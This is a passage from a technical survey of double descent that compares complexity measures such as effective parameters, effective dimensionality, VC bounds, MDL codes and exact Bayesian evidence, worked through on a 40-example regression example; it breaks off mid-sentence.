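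The plots in the U-turn paper also show a family of U-shaped curves, one for each number of trees or excess features. On the digit data, the larger models lie on the lower curves. "Back to U" therefore describes each curve fairly, but a modeller choosing between a small and a large model also has to know which curve is lower. Whether double descent folds back into U shapes depends on the complexity measure, since an MDL complexity built for overparameterized models gives the opposite finding.

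### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Patil and colleagues propose a count that applies to any prediction method, whether or not one can write out its weights. They start from the gap between test error and training error, which statisticians call optimism. For least squares on k Gaussian features, with nothing relevant left out, the expected gap is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{k}{n-k-1}\right).$$

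Any other model's degrees of freedom are the value of k, not necessarily a whole number, that makes this expression equal to the model's gap. The expression goes to infinity at k = n − 1, so the degrees of freedom can't exceed 39 in the example. Every overparameterized model therefore has an equivalent among the ordinary regressions with fewer features than examples.

The effective parameter count has two versions. The intrinsic version comes from training and testing the model on pure noise, so it measures only the model's capacity to overfit. For least squares, it equals d below the threshold. Beyond the threshold, solving the equation for the example gives 38.1 at 42 features, 29.5 at 55, 20.9 at 100 and 17.5 at 200. Patil and colleagues proved that in large samples this count rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it, including when features are correlated.

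For very large models, p falls to zero but the intrinsic count does not. In the limit of infinitely many features, the minimum-norm solution predicts zero at every new input but still reproduces the noise at the training inputs. This leaves a gap of σ², the same as for an ordinary regression on 15 features. An earlier measure, proposed by Luan and colleagues in 2021, also reflects some of this memorization. For least squares, it is the average of p at the training inputs and p at new inputs, which is 20 with 15 features and 25 with 200.

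In the other version, which Patil and colleagues call emergent, the model is trained on the actual outcomes, so the count also reflects bias. With σ² set to 0.04, the emergent count is 22.8 at 15 features, 35.7 at 55 and 37.2 at 200. Unlike the intrinsic count, it is higher for the model with 200 features than for the one with 55, which matches the order of their test errors.

### Training inputs and test inputs in neural networks

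A trained network does not come with a list of weights on its training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, recover approximate ones by following the training run. Each step of gradient descent changes the network's parameters slightly, and for a small enough step the change in a prediction is nearly linear in the change in the parameters. With squared loss, that change is also linear in the training labels. Adding up all the steps gives

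$$\hat f(x) \approx s(x)\,y + c(x),$$

where s(x) is the row of weights, y holds the training labels, and c(x) comes from the network's random predictions before training.

They applied this to networks with one hidden layer that learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent as the networks became wider. The effective parameter count p kept rising with width at the training inputs, but at test inputs it rose only up to the interpolation threshold and then fell. Past that threshold, wider networks thus relied more on individual labels to reproduce the training data but averaged over more labels to classify new pictures.

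The two counts also moved apart over time in experiments on grokking, where a network starts to predict well long after it has fitted its training data. Test error kept falling as the difference between them grew. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite this measure as an example of research on double descent that proved useful for studying other phenomena.

The approximation requires small learning rates and gradients for every training and test example at every step, so the evidence comes from small networks. The count also excludes c(x). In regression, for example, if gradient descent starts from a nonzero vector in a direction the training inputs do not determine, that vector stays in the fit and raises the expected test error without changing p.

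### Effective dimensionality from curvature

A different count uses the shape of the training loss around the fitted parameters. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revive a measure that David MacKay applied to Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and let z be a positive constant. The effective dimensionality is

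$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if the curvature of the loss along it is much larger than z, and almost 0 if the loss is nearly flat along it. The sum therefore counts the directions that the data have determined, whereas BIC assumes that the data have determined all d.

Maddox and colleagues illustrated the difference with a network of 2,181 parameters that classified points on a two-dimensional spiral. Moving the parameters by about 10 along the 500 flattest directions changed none of the predicted labels, while moving them by only 0.1 along the three steepest directions shifted the class boundary substantially.

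Maddox and colleagues then trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. Among those with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality, computed from the training data alone, had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. It was high for networks that could only just fit the data and lower for wider ones. They interpret this as the wider networks compressing the data better, though effective dimensionality does not measure the networks' actual code lengths.

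The correlation is strong, but it is not unique to curvature. The logarithm of the path-norm, which sums the squared products of weights along all paths through the network, correlated equally well with test loss and better with test error (0.98 against 0.92). Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimensionality because it has a clearer interpretation.

Effective dimensionality also depends on the network's parameterization. With ReLU units, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterization and similarly low training loss.

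In unregularized linear regression, effective dimensionality does not capture the second descent, as Curth and colleagues point out. As z goes to zero, it approaches the number of nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX, which for Gaussian features is n whenever d is at least n. With a fixed positive z, the sum still cannot fall, because adding a feature never lowers any of the n largest eigenvalues. Maddox and colleagues do plot a falling effective dimensionality for a linear model with 200 examples and 20 informative features among many useless ones, which suggests that the scale of the features or of z changed with d in their calculation.

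### The explanation from VC theory

The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that those classifiers can label in every possible way. Nakkiran and colleagues dismissed it as an explanation of double descent because it does not depend on the training procedure. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, reply that training restricts which classifiers a network can learn, so the relevant VC dimension may be far smaller than the number of parameters.

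For linear classifiers on d features, with the training inputs scaled to lie within a sphere of radius 1, they use the estimate

$$h \le \min\big(\|w\|^2,\,d\big)+1,$$

where w holds the fitted coefficients. When the training error is zero, their bound on the test error is

$$\frac{3h}{n}\left(\ln\frac{n}{h}+1\right).$$

In small models, d limits h, and adding features lowers the training error but raises h, as in the textbook account. In large models, the norm limits h more tightly than d does. Adding features then lowers the norm, which lowers the bound.

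Lee and Cherkassky compared the bound with classifiers trained on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8. For least squares, the threshold was about 800 features, one per image. The support vector machine reached zero training error at about 100 features, where a plane could first separate the two classes. Wrong labels raised the support vector machine's threshold but not that of least squares. In both cases, the bound had roughly the same shape as the test error curve. With noisy labels, the best small model beat the models on the second descent.

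The height of the bound is less informative. At 2,000 features the least-squares classifier had a squared norm of 3.3, so h is at most 4.3 and the bound is about 10%, while the measured error was 3.7%. Lee and Cherkassky also replaced the theory's worst-case constants with smaller ones that worked well on several datasets, so the constants came partly from the data that the theory is supposed to explain. Even smaller constants matched clean data more closely, but with 5% wrong labels the "bound" fell below the measured error.

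For networks with trained hidden layers, they modelled only the second descent, using the squared norm of the output weights in place of h. This rests on the hypothesis that wide networks behave almost like linear classifiers on fixed features. A falling norm does not always mean better generalization, as the regression with 40 examples showed.

### Does the count predict the curve or only describe it?

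One objection to all these measures is that they can be computed only after the model is trained, whereas BIC's penalty depends only on d and n. If a count obtained after training peaks where test error peaks, it may just restate that result without explaining it.

The objection is decisive against the emergent degrees of freedom as an explanation. A model that fits the training data exactly has zero training error, so the gap between its test and training error equals its test error. Among such models, the emergent count increases with test error, so it must rank them correctly. In practice, Patil and colleagues compute the count from an estimate of prediction error, such as cross-validation. The count is therefore useful for comparing models but cannot predict their errors.

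This objection is much weaker against p and the intrinsic degrees of freedom. In linear regression, the weights on the training labels depend only on the inputs, so one can compute p before collecting any labels. The formula gives the location of the peak and the factor by which it amplifies noise. Computing the intrinsic degrees of freedom doesn't require the real labels either, since it involves training the model on noise.

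Curth and colleagues tested the count on boosted trees, whose weights do depend on the labels. They trained models with six settings for tree size and seven learning rates, and kept the combinations that reached almost zero training error, so training error could not distinguish them. The model with the lowest p at the test inputs also had the lowest test error, and finding it required no test labels. It did about as well as the best model that did not fit the training data exactly, which they had chosen using test error. They call this evidence "anecdotal", but it shows that the effective parameter count can provide information that training error does not.

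The same rule fails in the regression with 40 examples when the strong features come first. It selects 200 features over 55, although the test error is 0.85 with 200 and 0.47 with 55. With no upper limit on d, it would choose a model that predicts zero for every new input. With the 100 features in random order, it correctly selects the largest model. The rule works if the candidate models miss about the same amount of signal, so that their test errors differ mainly because of variance.

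Curth and colleagues also suggest that effective parameters might fix the classical criteria. Simply replacing d with p at new inputs does not fix BIC in this example. With known noise variance, the lowest score below the threshold becomes about 124, at 10 features, where the test error is 0.13. The model with 200 features scores lower, at 37, because its training error is zero and its p is only 10. BIC does much better here with the raw parameter count.

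## MDL with codes built for more parameters than data

MDL requires a code, but the code need not add length for each parameter. A sender can avoid the infinite normalizer of ordinary NML by choosing beforehand which parameter values get short codes.

### Luckiness NML

Choose a nonnegative function v(θ), the luckiness function, before seeing the data. Luckiness NML then puts the likelihood times this weight where NML has the likelihood alone:

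$$q(y)=\frac{\max_\theta\, p(y\mid\theta)\,v(\theta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int \max_\theta\, p(y'\mid\theta)\,v(\theta)\,dy'.$$

If θ̂ is the parameter setting that attains the maximum in the numerator, the code length is

$$-\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)-\log v(\hat\theta)+\log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every dataset. If the sender is lucky, the weighted best fit has a large weight and the middle term is small. Otherwise the middle term is large. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) explains that the code is still optimal once −log v(θ̂) is subtracted from the regret. The code's remaining regret is the same for every dataset, and no other code has a smaller worst case.

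A constant weight gives ordinary NML. A weight of 1 inside some region and 0 outside it restricts the parameters to that region, as *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) notes. The weights need not sum to 1, and Grünwald and Roos treat luckiness functions as a generalization of both penalties and priors.

Ridge regression supplies a natural weight for linear models:

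$$v(\theta)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Maximizing the likelihood times this weight is the same as minimizing ‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖², so θ̂ is the ridge solution. A single training example whose squared features sum to ρ shows why Z becomes finite. Without the weight, the model fits every outcome y equally well, so the numerator is constant in y and the area under it is infinite. With the weight, large outcomes require large coefficients, which are penalized, so the numerator becomes a bell curve in y with variance σ²(1 + ρ/λ). The area under this curve is Z = √(1 + ρ/λ), regardless of the number of features that contribute to ρ. With 200 features equal to 1 and λ = 8, log Z is ½ log 26, or about 1.6.

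Averaging the likelihood over a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/λ on each coefficient gives the same bell curve, so this form of MDL coincides with the Bayesian evidence in linear regression with a ridge penalty.

*High-dimensional Penalty Selection via Minimum Description Length Principle* (2018) describes the size of Z as a measure of how much the penalized method will overfit random data. Z is large when the penalty is weak, because the method can then fit almost anything.

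### MDL-COMP

Dwivedi and colleagues built a complexity measure, MDL-COMP, from these codes. They assume the outcomes y equal Xθ* plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and calculate how many more bits the best ridge-based code uses, on average, than a code that uses the true distribution. They then add the number of bits needed to tell the receiver which ridge penalties the code uses, and divide the total by n.

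These codes allow a separate penalty λ_i for each eigenvector of XᵀX. The receiver knows X and can compute the eigenvectors, so the sender transmits only the penalties. A general penalty matrix might compress the outcomes better, but describing it would take on the order of d² or n² numbers, whichever is smaller, and would take more space than the data.

Let ρ_i be the eigenvalue for direction i, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and let w_i be the component of θ* in that direction. The expected excess code length from direction i is

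$$\frac12\left[\frac{1+\rho_i w_i^2/\sigma^2}{1+\rho_i/\lambda_i}+\log\left(1+\frac{\rho_i}{\lambda_i}\right)-1\right].$$

A small λ_i reduces the first term, the cost of misfit and of large coefficients, but raises the second, the normalizer. The sum is smallest at λ_i = σ²/w_i², so directions with a strong signal get a light penalty. The excess is then ½ log(1 + ρ_i w_i²/σ²). Dwivedi and colleagues charge ½ log λ_i for transmitting the penalty, which gives

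$$\text{MDL-COMP}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{w_i^2}+\rho_i\right).$$

Here m is the smaller of n and d. The sum never has more than n terms because the training inputs do not vary in the remaining directions, so the code uses no bits on them. For independent features of variance 1 and d well below n, each ρ_i is close to n, and the sum has d terms of similar size, so it grows roughly linearly in d. For d well above n, the sum has n terms, each ρ_i is close to d, and each w_i² is about S/d, where S is again the total squared signal. The argument of the logarithm is therefore about d(1 + σ²/S), and MDL-COMP grows like half of log d.

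The next table shows this calculation for the regression with 40 examples, noise variance 0.04 and the strongest features first. The calculation treats the signal as evenly spread over the eigenvectors, a simplification that Dwivedi and colleagues also use. Code lengths are totals for the dataset in natural-log units, and dividing their sum by 40 gives MDL-COMP.

| Features d | BIC's (d/2) log n | Excess code length | Cost of the penalties | Sum | Minimum-norm test error |
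|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 13 | −4 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 28 | 30 | −4 | 26 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 74 | 51 | 10 | 61 | ∞ |
| 55 | 101 | 56 | 16 | 72 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 184 | 61 | 28 | 89 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 369 | 63 | 42 | 105 | 0.85 |

With few features, the excess code length is close to BIC's penalty. Beyond the threshold it levels off and cannot exceed 20 log 26, about 65, however many features the modeller adds. It does not peak at 40 features, where the minimum-norm solution is at its worst.

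For large d, nearly all the growth in MDL-COMP comes from transmitting the penalties, and this is the weakest part of the definition. A real code length cannot be negative, but ½ log λ_i is negative whenever λ_i is below 1, as in the first two rows. The length assigned to the penalties also depends on the features' units. Multiplying every feature by 10 shrinks each coefficient by the same factor and leaves the predictions and the excess code length unchanged, but it raises MDL-COMP beyond the threshold by log 10, or 2.3. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a proper code would also have to fix the precision of each λ_i, but they leave out the length this would add, as is conventional in the MDL literature.

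Simulations of MDL-COMP used n = 200, noise variances of 1 and 0.01, and a true coefficient vector of length 1. With Gaussian features whose variances were equal or declined slowly, MDL-COMP rose linearly up to d = 200 and then logarithmically. When the first few features had variance 16 and the rest had variance 1, the growth was in some cases not linear even below d = n. So two models with the same d and n can differ in MDL-COMP, although BIC gives them the same complexity penalty.

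Dwivedi and colleagues extended the definition to kernel methods, which are linear regressions on an implicit, often infinite, set of features. For these methods, they used a single penalty and obtained upper bounds on complexity. For kernels that correspond to very wide neural networks, the bound can fall as the input dimension grows, if n is large and fixed and the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change too much. This result concerns the input dimension, so it isn't evidence that complexity falls as a network gains parameters.

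### A bound on error at the training inputs

Dwivedi and colleagues proved that the penalties that minimize the excess code length also minimize the error at the training inputs, measured against the noiseless outcomes. Write a_i = ρ_i w_i²/σ² for the strength of the signal relative to the noise in direction i. With m again the smaller of n and d, the expected error under these penalties is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a_i}{1+a_i}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log(1+a_i).$$

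The sum on the right is twice the total excess code length, so a short code guarantees a small error of this kind. The first half of the theorem is more useful because it shows that compressing the outcomes and predicting them at the same inputs require exactly the same penalties.

The bound is loose when the signal is strong. Each term on the left is less than 1, so the error can never exceed σ², which is 0.04 in the example, but at 200 features the right-hand side is about 0.13. The theorem also does not cover error at new inputs, the only place the double descent peak appears. Dwivedi and colleagues list a guarantee for new inputs as an open problem.

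### Tuning ridge regression by code length

MDL-COMP depends on the unknown θ*, so nobody can compute it from data. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore propose a practical version with one penalty for all directions:

$$\min_\lambda \frac1n\left[\frac{\|y-X\hat\theta\|^2+\lambda\|\hat\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,d)}\log\left(1+\frac{\rho_i}{\lambda}\right)\right],$$

where θ̂ is the ridge solution for that λ. Apart from a constant, this is the luckiness NML code length of the observed outcomes. Its main use is to choose λ without holding out any data. Cross-validation with k folds has to fit the model k times for each λ, while this criterion needs one fit.

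Their main simulation had 100 training examples, noise variance 1 and a true model with 50 features. They fitted models with 10 to 1,000 features and tried 20 values of λ for each. The λ with the shortest code usually came close to minimizing test error, and its predictions were about as good as those from leave-one-out cross-validation. Least squares without a penalty had the usual peak in test error at 100 features. Ridge regression tuned by either method had a U-shaped test error curve with its minimum at 50 features.

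They also compared the two tuning methods on 19 tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting car prices and election results. For each dataset, they kept all the features and reduced the number of training examples. The code-length criterion tended to do better when examples were scarce, and its advantage shrank as n grew. On a longer list of 28 datasets, they cut the training set until n equalled d. Cross-validation failed numerically on 8 of these. On the other 20, the code-length criterion had the lower test error 17 times, sometimes by a wide margin, as with one set of house prices (1.01 against 4.37).

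The brain-imaging study used 7,200 time points from people watching films. It predicted the response at each of 50 locations in the visual cortex from 1,280 features of the video. At every location, the criterion predicted better than automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method with an adaptive prior on the coefficients. Cross-validation predicted slightly better than the criterion at most locations and clearly worse at the rest. Across locations, the correlation between estimated excess code length and test error was 0.69.

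These results are good evidence that a code length can set a ridge penalty. They provide little evidence about double descent, because in the real-data experiments d was fixed for each dataset, and in the brain study it was less than a fifth of n.

### The measure or the estimator

Dwivedi and colleagues argue that a test error curve can have an unexpected shape either because the horizontal axis shows a poor measure of complexity or because the vertical axis shows the error of a poor estimator. They tested both explanations for double descent. Because MDL-COMP still rises with d, the curve keeps its peak and second descent when MDL-COMP replaces d on the horizontal axis. Switching from least squares to tuned ridge regression restores the U-shaped curve with either measure on the axis. They conclude that double descent is probably the result of "a poor choice of estimators in ill-posed regimes",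 although they also reject parameter count as a measure of complexity.

The result of the first check was inevitable, because any measure that always increases with d keeps the models in the same order. Such a measure can stretch or compress the curve but cannot remove a descent. The check does rule out the explanation that double descent is an illusion caused by counting parameters instead of using MDL-COMP.

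MDL-COMP misses the double descent peak because it describes the best-penalized ridge fit, whereas the double descent curve shows the error of the minimum-norm fit, which is the limit of the ridge fit as the penalty λ goes to zero. In that limit, log(1 + ρ_i/λ) goes to infinity at every d, so the ridge codes assign the minimum-norm fit no finite complexity. Another measure, the effective parameter count of Curth and colleagues, describes the minimum-norm fit itself and does peak at the interpolation threshold.

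MDL-COMP also leaves out the extra code length that comes from omitting relevant features, which matters for choosing d. Dwivedi and colleagues compare their code with the best one available for the included features, so the signal from the omitted ones cancels. The measure rises from the first feature onwards and on its own does not predict even the first descent.

The second check is stronger, and it agrees with the theory of ridge regression on Gaussian features. It explains the peak but not why very large models are sometimes the best. In the simulations the signal was confined to the first 50 features, which favours models of moderate size. In Hastie and colleagues' example, where the features all measure a few hidden quantities, the largest models are the best and need no penalty, so that second descent is not an artifact of the estimator.

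### The volume of a model

Cheema and Sugiyama (2020), in *Double Descent Risk and Volume Saturation Effects*, kept the large-sample expansion of NML and examined the term that BIC drops, log ∫ √det I(θ) dθ. This term is the logarithm of the model's geometric volume, which reflects how many distinguishable distributions the model contains. They argue that this volume can shrink as d grows, and so offset the penalty (d/2) log n.

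For linear regression, they require the squared coefficients to add up to at most P. The coefficients then lie in a d-dimensional ball of fixed radius, whose volume goes to zero as d increases. The other factor in the model's volume, √det(XᵀX), is zero once d exceeds n. To avoid this, they add α = dσ²/P to each diagonal entry of XᵀX, as in ridge regression.

One part of the result is the channel capacity from communication theory, which here is the most information that the outcomes can carry about the coefficients. When P equals S, it is the excess code length in the table above, and it levels off for the same reason. Cheema and Sugiyama take this leveling off, together with the shrinking ball, as a reason why test error need not explode in very large models.

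Their own formula does not support the second half of that argument. Their upper bound on the full complexity for d > n is

$$\frac d2\log\frac{nd}{2\pi e}+\frac n2\log\left(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right)+\log B_d,$$

where B_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Stirling's approximation gives log B_d ≈ (d/2) log(2πe/d) − ½ log(πd). The shrinking volume therefore cancels the extra log d that came from the added diagonal entries, and what remains grows like (d/2) log n, which is BIC's penalty again. At 200 features the bound for the 40-example regression is about 431, more than the 369 from BIC's term alone.

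Cheema and Sugiyama also ran ridge regressions with 300, 600 and 900 examples, up to 2,500 features and three fixed penalties. With a weak penalty, the error still peaked where the number of features d equals the number of examples n. A strong penalty removed the peak, and the error curves levelled off at about the same value for large d. These results agree with other studies of ridge regression, but they do not test the volume formula because Cheema and Sugiyama did not compute it for these runs.

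For a second family, which includes Boltzmann machines without hidden units, they found that the MDL expression rises and then falls as d grows. A Boltzmann machine is a probability model for a set of interacting binary variables. Its parameters can be written as coordinates in a region whose volume is 1/(d − 1)!. This volume eventually shrinks faster than any penalty proportional to d grows.

The penalty's apparent second descent is probably an artefact of the expansion, which is reliable only for d much smaller than n. If a larger model contains a smaller one, its maximized likelihood is at least as high on every dataset, so its exact NML complexity cannot be lower. The fall also does not begin near the interpolation threshold. If we ignore the part of the formula that depends on the model's structure, the penalty starts to fall near d = √(n/2πe), which is only about 24 parameters for 10,000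 examples.

### Predictive NML

Predictive NML applies minimax regret only to the next prediction, which is also what test error evaluates. For a new input x and each possible outcome y, it adds the pair (x, y) to the training data, refits the model and computes the probability density that the refitted model gives to y. Dividing these densities by their integral over y gives the prediction, and the logarithm of the integral is its regret. The regret is large when the model could fit many different outcomes at x, so a large regret is a sign that this particular prediction may be unreliable.

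Bibas and Feder (2021), in *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, start from a formula for least squares with no more features than examples:

$$\Gamma(x)=\log\left(1+x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x\right).$$

The second term inside the logarithm is the sum of the squared weights that the prediction puts on the training outcomes, the same quantity that defines the effective parameter count. For Gaussian features, its average is d/(n − d − 1). In the 40-example regression, the whole expression inside the logarithm therefore averages 1.63 at 15 features and 39 at 38 features, the same factors by which noise raises the test error. An MDL regret therefore predicts the rise in test error to the peak without using any outcomes.

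Beyond the threshold every outcome at x allows a perfect fit, and the regret is again infinite. Bibas and Feder limit the refitted models to coefficient vectors no longer than the minimum-norm solution θ̂ for the training data. The effect of this limit depends on x⊥, the part of x perpendicular to all the training inputs. If a minimum-norm fit also has to pass through (x, y), its squared length is

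$$\|\hat\theta\|^2+\frac{(y-x^\top\hat\theta)^2}{\|x_\perp\|^2}.$$

If ‖x⊥‖² is 0.01, an outcome that differs from the prediction by 1 adds 100 to the squared length. An exact fit to that outcome would exceed the limit, so the prediction is comparatively safe. If ‖x⊥‖² is 4, the same outcome adds only 0.25.

In a small demonstration, Bibas and Feder fitted 10, 20 and 50 cosine waves to 8 points. The regret was low near the training points and higher between them. The model with 10 parameters, just past the threshold, had a higher regret than the two larger models. They relate this difference to the norm of the minimum-norm solution, which was 295,552 with 10 parameters, 0.15 with 20 and 0.04 with 50.

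They then used nine public datasets with 4 to 16 features each, on subjects such as concrete strength and wine quality. They held the features fixed and removed training examples. Test loss (minus the log probability of the true outcome) rose until n equalled d, then fell as the training sets shrank further. The regret also peaked at n = d and then fell. This is the only one of the three MDL approaches here that tracks both the peak and the second descent on real data. But the experiment varied the sample size instead of the model size, and the fits beyond the threshold used at most 15 examples.

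Bibas and Feder also derived an upper bound on the regret, which had a similar shape. The directly computed regret is the better evidence, because rescaling all the features changes the bound but not the regret.

Low regret means that the prediction is nearly as good as that of the best permitted model chosen after seeing the answer. The prediction can still be poor if all the permitted models are poor. In the 40-example regression with 200 features, the minimum-norm solution has a much smaller norm than the vector of true coefficients. The limit on the norm then excludes the true coefficients, so the regret does not measure the signal that the fit has lost.

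*Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (Bibas, 2024) replaces the limit on length with the ridge luckiness function, which keeps the regret finite for any d. The resulting predictions differ from those of ridge regression, moving towards zero when x lies mostly in directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. On 50 tabular datasets, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to 20% compared with ridge regression.

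Bibas also gives the regret for ridge regression with a fixed penalty, without the luckiness weight. It has the same form as Γ(x), with XᵀX + λI in place of XᵀX. With the tuned penalty of 2.2 at 40 features, the expression inside the logarithm averages about 4.8; without a penalty, the average is infinite. So the tuned penalty, which removes the peak in test error, also removes the peak in regret.

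## The marginal likelihood computed without BIC's approximation

BIC adds log n for every parameter because its derivation assumes that the data determine every parameter. Linear regression with a Gaussian prior doesn't require this assumption, because the marginal likelihood, or evidence, has an exact formula for any number of features d. The exact penalty depends on the prior and can stay finite even with infinitely many features.

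### The exact penalty in linear regression

Suppose that coefficient j has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance v_j, and write V for the diagonal matrix of these variances. The outcomes are then sums of Gaussian variables, so the model gives them a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance C = σ²I + XVXᵀ. Minus twice the log evidence, without the constant that the BIC scores also left out, is

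$$y^\top C^{-1}y+\log\det\left(I+\frac{XVX^\top}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Lower scores are better. The first term measures misfit and is the minimum of ‖y − Xb‖²/σ² + Σ_j b_j²/v_j over all coefficients b. The second term is the penalty that BIC replaces with d log n.

If the columns of X are perpendicular and each has squared length n, the penalty is a sum over features:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\left(1+\frac{n v_j}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

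With 40 examples and noise variance 0.04, a coefficient with prior variance 1 adds 6.9 to the penalty, nearly twice BIC's 3.7. A coefficient with prior variance 0.0001 adds only 0.1. If n grows while the prior stays fixed, each coefficient's term approaches log n plus a constant, which is how BIC arises. When there are more than n features, their columns cannot all be perpendicular, and the sum of these terms is an upper bound on the penalty. So if the prior variances have a finite total, the penalty stays bounded however many features are added. A machine learning course at the University of Edinburgh teaches that, for models of this kind, we often don't need to worry about the precise number of basis functions.

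Polson and Sokolov use a formula, the Dickey-Savage density ratio, that shows when extra parameters add no penalty. Take a small model m inside a larger model M, with the same prior on the parameters they share, and write θ₊ for the extra parameters. Then

$$\frac{p(D\mid m)}{p(D\mid M)}=\frac{p(\theta_+=0\mid D,M)}{p(\theta_+=0\mid M)}.$$

If the data contain no information about the extra parameters, their distribution stays the same and the ratio is 1. If the distribution of one extra coefficient stays centred on zero but the data reduce its standard deviation from 1 to 0.032, the density at zero rises about 32-fold and the evidence favours the small model by that factor.

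The next table gives the expected score for the regression with 40 examples, with features added from strongest to weakest, under three priors. The equal prior gives every coefficient variance 1. The tuned prior also gives all coefficients the same variance, chosen to maximize the evidence at each d. The falling prior sets v_j to the true squared coefficient, 6/(π²j²).

| Features d | BIC | Equal prior | Tuned prior | Falling prior |
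|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 167 | 162 | 159 |
| 15 | 105 | 151 | 124 | 106 |
| 30 | 126 | 207 | 137 | 99 |
| 40 | 148 | 240 | 146 | 98 |
| 55 | 203 | 269 | 153 | 97 |
| 200 | 738 | 336 | 166 | 97 |

Even with the equal prior, the marginal likelihood penalizes large models far less than BIC does. From 55 to 200 features, its score rises by 67 because the data can constrain at most 40 directions, while BIC rises by 535.

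Under the tuned prior, the score is lowest at 14 features, close to where tuned ridge regression has its lowest test error, and it levels off near 170. If Belkin and colleagues' 100 features enter in random order instead, the tuned score keeps improving and reaches its best value, about 162, with all 100. The model with all 100 features also has the lowest test error, whereas BIC picks the model at the interpolation threshold.

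Under the falling prior, an extra feature never worsens the expected score. A model with infinitely many features incurs a penalty of about 57, roughly what BIC adds for 15 features. The posterior mean of that infinite model has a test error of about 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the best least-squares fit and about 0.12 for the best tuned ridge fit. But this prior uses the true rate at which the coefficients shrink, which a modeller would have to guess or estimate.

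### Evidence that improves with every added input

Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes*, proved that the marginal likelihood can improve steadily as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance given by a formula called the kernel. Linear regression with a Gaussian prior is one example, and d equals the number of parameters only in this linear case.

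The theorem assumes that the input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, that n and d are both large with a fixed ratio, and that the outcomes are noise of variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. In the linear case, the model's noise variance must also be set below 1. Under these conditions, if the prior scale is chosen to maximize the evidence at each d, the expected evidence rises with every increase in d. In simulations with a fixed prior scale, the evidence eventually fell as d increased.

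Inputs unrelated to the outcomes help because the model assumes too little noise, so the prior on the coefficients has to account for the rest of the variation. With few inputs, the prior can only produce outcomes that vary along a few directions, but with very many, XXᵀ is nearly proportional to the identity matrix, so a function drawn from the prior takes almost independent values at the training points, just like noise.

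With an assumed noise variance of 0.1 and the best prior scale given by the formula, minus the log evidence divided by n falls from 4.77 with no inputs to 1.97 at d = n and towards 1.42 for very large d. The test error of the posterior mean starts at 1, rises to about 3.0 at d = n and returns towards 1. The evidence therefore improves throughout, even though no model can do better than predicting zero. If the modeller also tuned the assumed noise variance, that variance would go to 1, and extra inputs would no longer improve the expected evidence.

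Hodgkinson and colleagues count a curve as double descent if it has one peak and falls from there on, even without an initial descent. They show that when the posterior is sufficiently narrow, such a peak in the squared error also appears in two measures of predictive loss. The peak also depends on what the prior scale is tuned for. When they chose it to minimize squared predictive loss instead of maximizing the evidence, the loss fell steadily as d increased.

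In experiments on medical scans, handwritten digits and small photographs, the evidence for the linear model also improved with d after the inputs were transformed to be uncorrelated. With 30 features of the scans, the evidence kept improving when columns of random numbers were added, but not when the added columns were zeros or copies of the 30 features. The paper suggests that artificial inputs might be useful but does not recommend them without further study.

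The improvement did not hold in simulations with a strong linear signal, or in some where half the inputs had variance 10 and half had variance 0.1. Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that normalized data limit the size of the signal, since the squared coefficients cannot add up to more than the variance of the outcomes. That limit is not enough in the regression with 40 examples. The signal there also has a total variance of 1, but it is concentrated in the first few features, and the tuned score gets worse from 14 features on.

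### Criteria for parameters drawn at random

Chen and colleagues derive new versions of AIC and BIC without assuming that n is much larger than d. Instead of the best-fitting parameters, they use parameters drawn at random by the Gibbs algorithm, with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−β × average training loss). When the loss is minus the log-likelihood and β = n, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior.

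Both penalties use the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which measures how far a distribution P is from Q and is zero only if they are the same. For BIC, Chen and colleagues start from an exact identity:

$$-\frac1n\log Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[\text{training loss}]+\frac1n D(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The divergence D(posterior‖prior) replaces BIC's penalty of (d/2) log n. Parameter directions that the data don't constrain again add no penalty. A second version of the criterion subtracts D(prior‖posterior)/n from the training loss averaged over the prior, which gives the same total.

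AIC's penalty stands for the gap between test loss and training loss. For the Gibbs algorithm this gap is exactly

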